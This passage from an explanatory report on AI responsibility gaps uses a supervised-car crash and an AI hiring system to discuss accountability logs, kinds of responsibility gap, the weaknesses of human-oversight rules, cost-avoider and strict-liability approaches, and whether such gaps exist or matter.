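| Earlier choices | Who approved the alarm's timing and left out driver monitoring | Who chose the traits, the training data and the pass mark |
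| What those people knew | Test results, known weaknesses, and the harm they expected | Bias tests, known weaknesses, and the harm they expected |
| What the system did | Software version, objects detected, time of each warning | Software version, score and the reasons for it |
| What the operator could do | Seconds available and the driver's view of the road | Files on the screen, time allowed and power to restore an applicant |
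| What the operator did | Steering, braking and gaze | Files opened, time spent and scores overruled |
| Result | Crash, near miss or safe takeover | Each rejection, and pass rates by group for each job |

With such a log, investigators in Tempe could have traced the late alarm to the one-second delay, then identified who approved the delay and what evidence that person had seen.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also recommend a values hierarchy, which connects a broad value to the features meant to serve it. For the scored interview, the value might be fairness. A more specific norm would be that accent should not affect the score, and the design requirement would be a test in which speakers with different accents record the same answers. If the developers never ran the test, the hierarchy would show that it was missing.

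A log that omits what the operator could see and change could be worse than no log, because the record would end at the recruiter's click on "approve". The dispute over missing crash data in *Benavides* showed that it also matters who holds the data, so a regulator might require companies to deposit a copy with someone independent. Even a complete log would show what caused an outcome without settling who is to blame, because forty people may each have made a small and reasonable contribution.

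### Four kinds of gap

So far in this report, "responsibility gap" has meant a harm for which no one seems to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a culpability gap and distinguish it from three other responsibility gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved in a crash has a valid excuse |
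| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A recruiter cannot tell an applicant why she failed |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A road agency cannot explain why it approved a car whose software is secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to do it | Engineers regard unfair rejections as the employer's problem |

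Excusing the recruiter from blame leaves the second gap open, because the applicant may accept that the recruiter did nothing wrong and still want to know what happened.

The gaps have causes besides opaque software. In public agencies, discretion has moved from officials who met citizens in person to the engineers and data analysts who build the systems, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors for some American states who could not or would not explain errors in welfare decisions.

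They therefore doubt that explainable AI is enough. An explanation may arrive only after the harm, and perhaps only experts will understand it. Blame does not always require an explanation either. A manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour can be blameworthy for that decision, however opaque the software is.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a report for the European Commission that also lists a compensation gap, in which nobody has to pay for the harm. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because a law can require someone to pay without finding anyone at fault.

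### Shedding responsibility by giving up control

If responsibility follows control, a company can avoid responsibility by giving up control. An employer could buy a program that nobody can explain and never compare its results for different groups. A car maker could let its software keep learning after the sale, then argue that nobody could have predicted what it learned. A company can also give an operator nominal authority, such as a brake pedal or an override button, and blame the operator when something goes wrong.

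Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that culpability gaps give people less reason to prevent their own wrong behaviour, because they can more easily avoid blame for it. Managers sometimes blame the software. In 2020, only 7 of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident doctors got doses in its first round of Covid-19 vaccinations, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms", according to *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024).

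On the ceiling reading, responsibility cannot exceed control, so a company cannot pass responsibility to an operator who has authority over a system but not the ability to control it. But excusing the operator does not return the responsibility to the company. To hold the company responsible, a defender of the principle must add that people also answer for control they could and should have kept. This extends the idea of prior fault from drivers to companies, and four invented cases test that extension.

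In the first case, a car maker leaves out a cheap camera that would detect distraction, although its engineers know that drivers' attention fades. The company has full control of the design and gives up some of its influence over crashes to save money, so the reply works well here.

A carmaker might let the car override the driver in emergency braking because drivers react too slowly. The driver loses control over the braking, but nobody has done anything wrong, since giving up control can be the responsible choice.

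Third, an employer buys an unexplainable hiring program because no seller offers an explainable one. Although the employer never had an understanding of the program to preserve, it could have kept its human screeners. It is therefore still responsible for the decision to automate if it could have foreseen serious unfairness.

Fourth, a small employer relies on a seller's convincing but false report of bias tests. The employer had no good reason to demand more control, and under the reply, the seller is responsible instead.

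The result in each case depends on how much control the company should have had. The company's duty to have that control applies before the harm, and blame for neglecting the duty is a separate responsibility that comes afterward. A critic may still call this circular, because control was supposed to determine responsibility and now a responsibility determines how much control a company ought to have. The reasoning is not circular as long as the duty has its own basis, such as how serious the foreseeable harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent.

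### Oversight rules that shield institutions

Laws can encourage giving people authority in name only. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and shift blame from agency leaders and vendors to front-line operators.

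Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Applied to hiring, his first stage would put the burden of proof on the employer. Suppose the employer adds 40 files with known scoring errors to its recruiters' lists, and the recruiters catch only 8. The employer could no longer present them as a safeguard, and would have to improve the review or stop using the program. The failed test would count against the employer's process before anyone could blame a recruiter for a missed error.

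Lawmakers have since addressed part of the criticism. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, although its duties for hiring systems will not apply until December 2027. California's new privacy rules count human involvement only if the person can interpret the output and change the result. Neither sets a minimum time for review. Time was still one of Green's concerns in 2025, when he told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

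A supporter of human review can also reply that it does more than catch errors. A rejected applicant who appeals can bring new facts, such as a faulty microphone, and reviewing a specific complaint is easier than scanning hundreds of scores. This is a good reason to keep appeals, but it does not show that routine approval protects anyone. Institutional oversight could also become a formality if the officials who approve a program just trust its vendor. Its advantage is that these officials have months to examine the program and the power to refuse it.

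### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

For example, suppose that crashes involving 10,000 supervised cars cost £1 million a year. The figures are invented.

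| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year | Crash costs prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | A yearly course at £50 each | £500,000 | £200,000 | −£300,000 |
| Maker | Attention monitoring at £40 per car | £400,000 | £700,000 | £300,000 |

The maker is the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the crashes at the lowest cost. It will save money by adding the monitoring if it has to pay for the crashes, whereas drivers who have to pay will find it cheaper to skip the course and accept the losses.

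This rule deals with the incentive objection. A maker that leaves out the monitoring has less control over crashes, but it could have prevented them for £40 a car, so it still pays. The rule also sets one standard for how much control a company should keep.

Calabresi's rule, however, assigns costs without regard to blame. After adding the monitoring, the maker would still pay for the remaining £300,000 of crashes, even though it had taken every precaution in the table that was worth its cost. The rule can also burden victims. If a £2 reflective armband would prevent most night-time collisions, the cheapest cost avoider might be the pedestrian, who did nothing wrong and never agreed to share the road with an automated car. Someone who accepts the proportionality principle can use the rule to divide costs among the companies and people who create a risk, but has reason to reject it when it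 leaves the loss with the victim.

When it is unclear who can avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi favoured placing the cost on the party that can most easily make a deal with the others. In hiring, that would be the vendor or the employer, because they already have a contract with each other and can agree on who will test for bias, whereas a thousand applicants cannot negotiate with either.

### Paying without fault

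Under strict liability, the maker is liable for harm even if it was not at fault. Victims do not have to identify which of the many people involved made the bad decision, and the company cannot avoid liability by arguing that it lacked control. But the cost could discourage companies from developing cars that would save lives. Compulsory insurance spreads the cost, and can keep some incentive for safety if insurers charge more for cars that crash more often.

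Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that users of fully autonomous cars share the cost of crashes, assuming the cars are at least as safe as an average driver. They accept a duty to intervene as an interim measure, as long as it reduces accidents and drivers have a real chance to act. But cars in Germany had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If autonomous cars crash even less often, users with nothing to do would have to stay alert for an event that may never happen. They argue that it would be a form of defamation for the state to publicly blame a user for a death they had no real chance to prevent.

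Users are still partly involved, because they choose to travel in a way that puts others at risk. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject making each user pay for their own car's accidents, since a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from other users and is merely unlucky. They conclude that all users should pay through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance travelled.

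Suppose a million autonomous cars each cover 10,000 kilometres a year and have one accident per 2 million kilometres. They would have 5,000 accidents a year. If each accident costs £50,000, the total is £250 million, or £250 per user if users split it equally. Under the rejected scheme, 5,000 users would owe £50,000 each and the others nothing.

Sharing the cost among users is fair to the unlucky user and to the pedestrian, but it somewhat weakens the incentive for the people who can improve the software. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit manufacturers' liability so that it does not block safer cars, but they would not remove it entirely. They think a company should stay liable if it acts as Ford did when it sold the Pinto despite knowing about major safety defects, because it thought the repairs were too expensive. The proposal also suits the supervised car less well, since its maker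 still expects the driver to prevent accidents and may be selling a car that needs more attention than people can give.

Compensation is harder to design for hiring. In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and the software rejected 30 of them. Suppose the job is worth £5,000 more to each of the 60 than their next-best option, and each would otherwise have had an equal chance of getting it. Each wrongly rejected applicant then lost a 1-in-60 chance, worth about £83. Each of the 30 good applicants on the list gained the same amount, because their chance rose from 1 in 60 to 1 in 30. A fund could pay £83 to each person who lost out, if anyone could identify them, but the money would not address their main complaint if the software had rejected them for their age or race.

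### Wanting an answer as well as money

A bereaved family may want to know why the car did not stop and whether the company has fixed the problem. They can receive an insurer's payment without learning either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that liability does nothing about risky conduct that has not caused provable harm, and that a rich company can treat damages as an ordinary expense. They want professionals to develop a culture of responsibility like the safety culture in aviation.

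Some philosophers think people can take responsibility for a harm without deserving blame for it. Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) whether someone could do this just by saying so. He means responsibility as answerability, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) describes as an obligation to explain and justify conduct. A chief engineer who publicly takes responsibility for a crash would then owe the victim's family an account of what happened, but would not be confessing to a fault.

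Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals are obliged to take responsibility because of the special connection between their own agency and the systems they develop. He regards legal liability as a workaround, since it determines who must pay but not who is morally responsible. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague recommend a voluntary version for healthcare, in which the people involved with an opaque diagnostic program accept some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for.

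A weakness of a voluntary system is that those with the most to explain can decline to answer. They might also press a junior employee to take responsibility in their place, which would create a moral crumple zone with the employee's apparent consent. The limits on responsibility help here too, because nobody should have to answer for a system unless they have access to its records, permission to disclose them and some power to change it. A recruiter who cannot explain an applicant's score, for example, cannot answer for it by apologising.

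### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace responsibility to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame is mistaken because nobody fits it. This is persuasive about blame, since wanting someone to blame does not make anyone blameworthy. It is less persuasive about a job applicant's demand for an explanation, which can be reasonable even if nobody is at fault.

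Kiener (2025) also denies that there is a gap, but for the opposite reason. He thinks harms caused by AI leave us with an abundance of responsible people. This view fits the two tables above, where every party decided something. It also avoids the pie fallacy, because one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. But a victim can still be left without an answer if every responsible person refers her to the next.

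Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but worry less about them. Königs challenges pessimists to say more precisely when gaps arise and why they are bad, and concludes that they need not concern us much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. They argue that society may accept such failures if the technology reduces risk overall, minimises the risk to each person, and is as reliable as technically feasible.

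Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, the way engineers have for bridges, and that engineers should not set the standard alone. They note that English courts used to rely on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be unreasonable or biased.

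Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious moral obligation. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, wrongs someone whatever she does. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, bear the burden themselves or delegate it to someone else, who then bears it. A machine does not suffer from making the choice, so delegating to one can reduce the burden, but only if we do not then look for a human to blame. Danaher limits the claim to some choices and some machines, and concedes that certain designs make the burden heavier.

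His argument might apply to a car that must hit one of two people no matter who programmed it, but it does not excuse most of the driving and hiring failures considered so far. When a car does not recognise a pedestrian, or a program marks down everyone over fifty, no competing obligation required the harm, so the people who could have made such errors rarer had no tragic choice to hand over.
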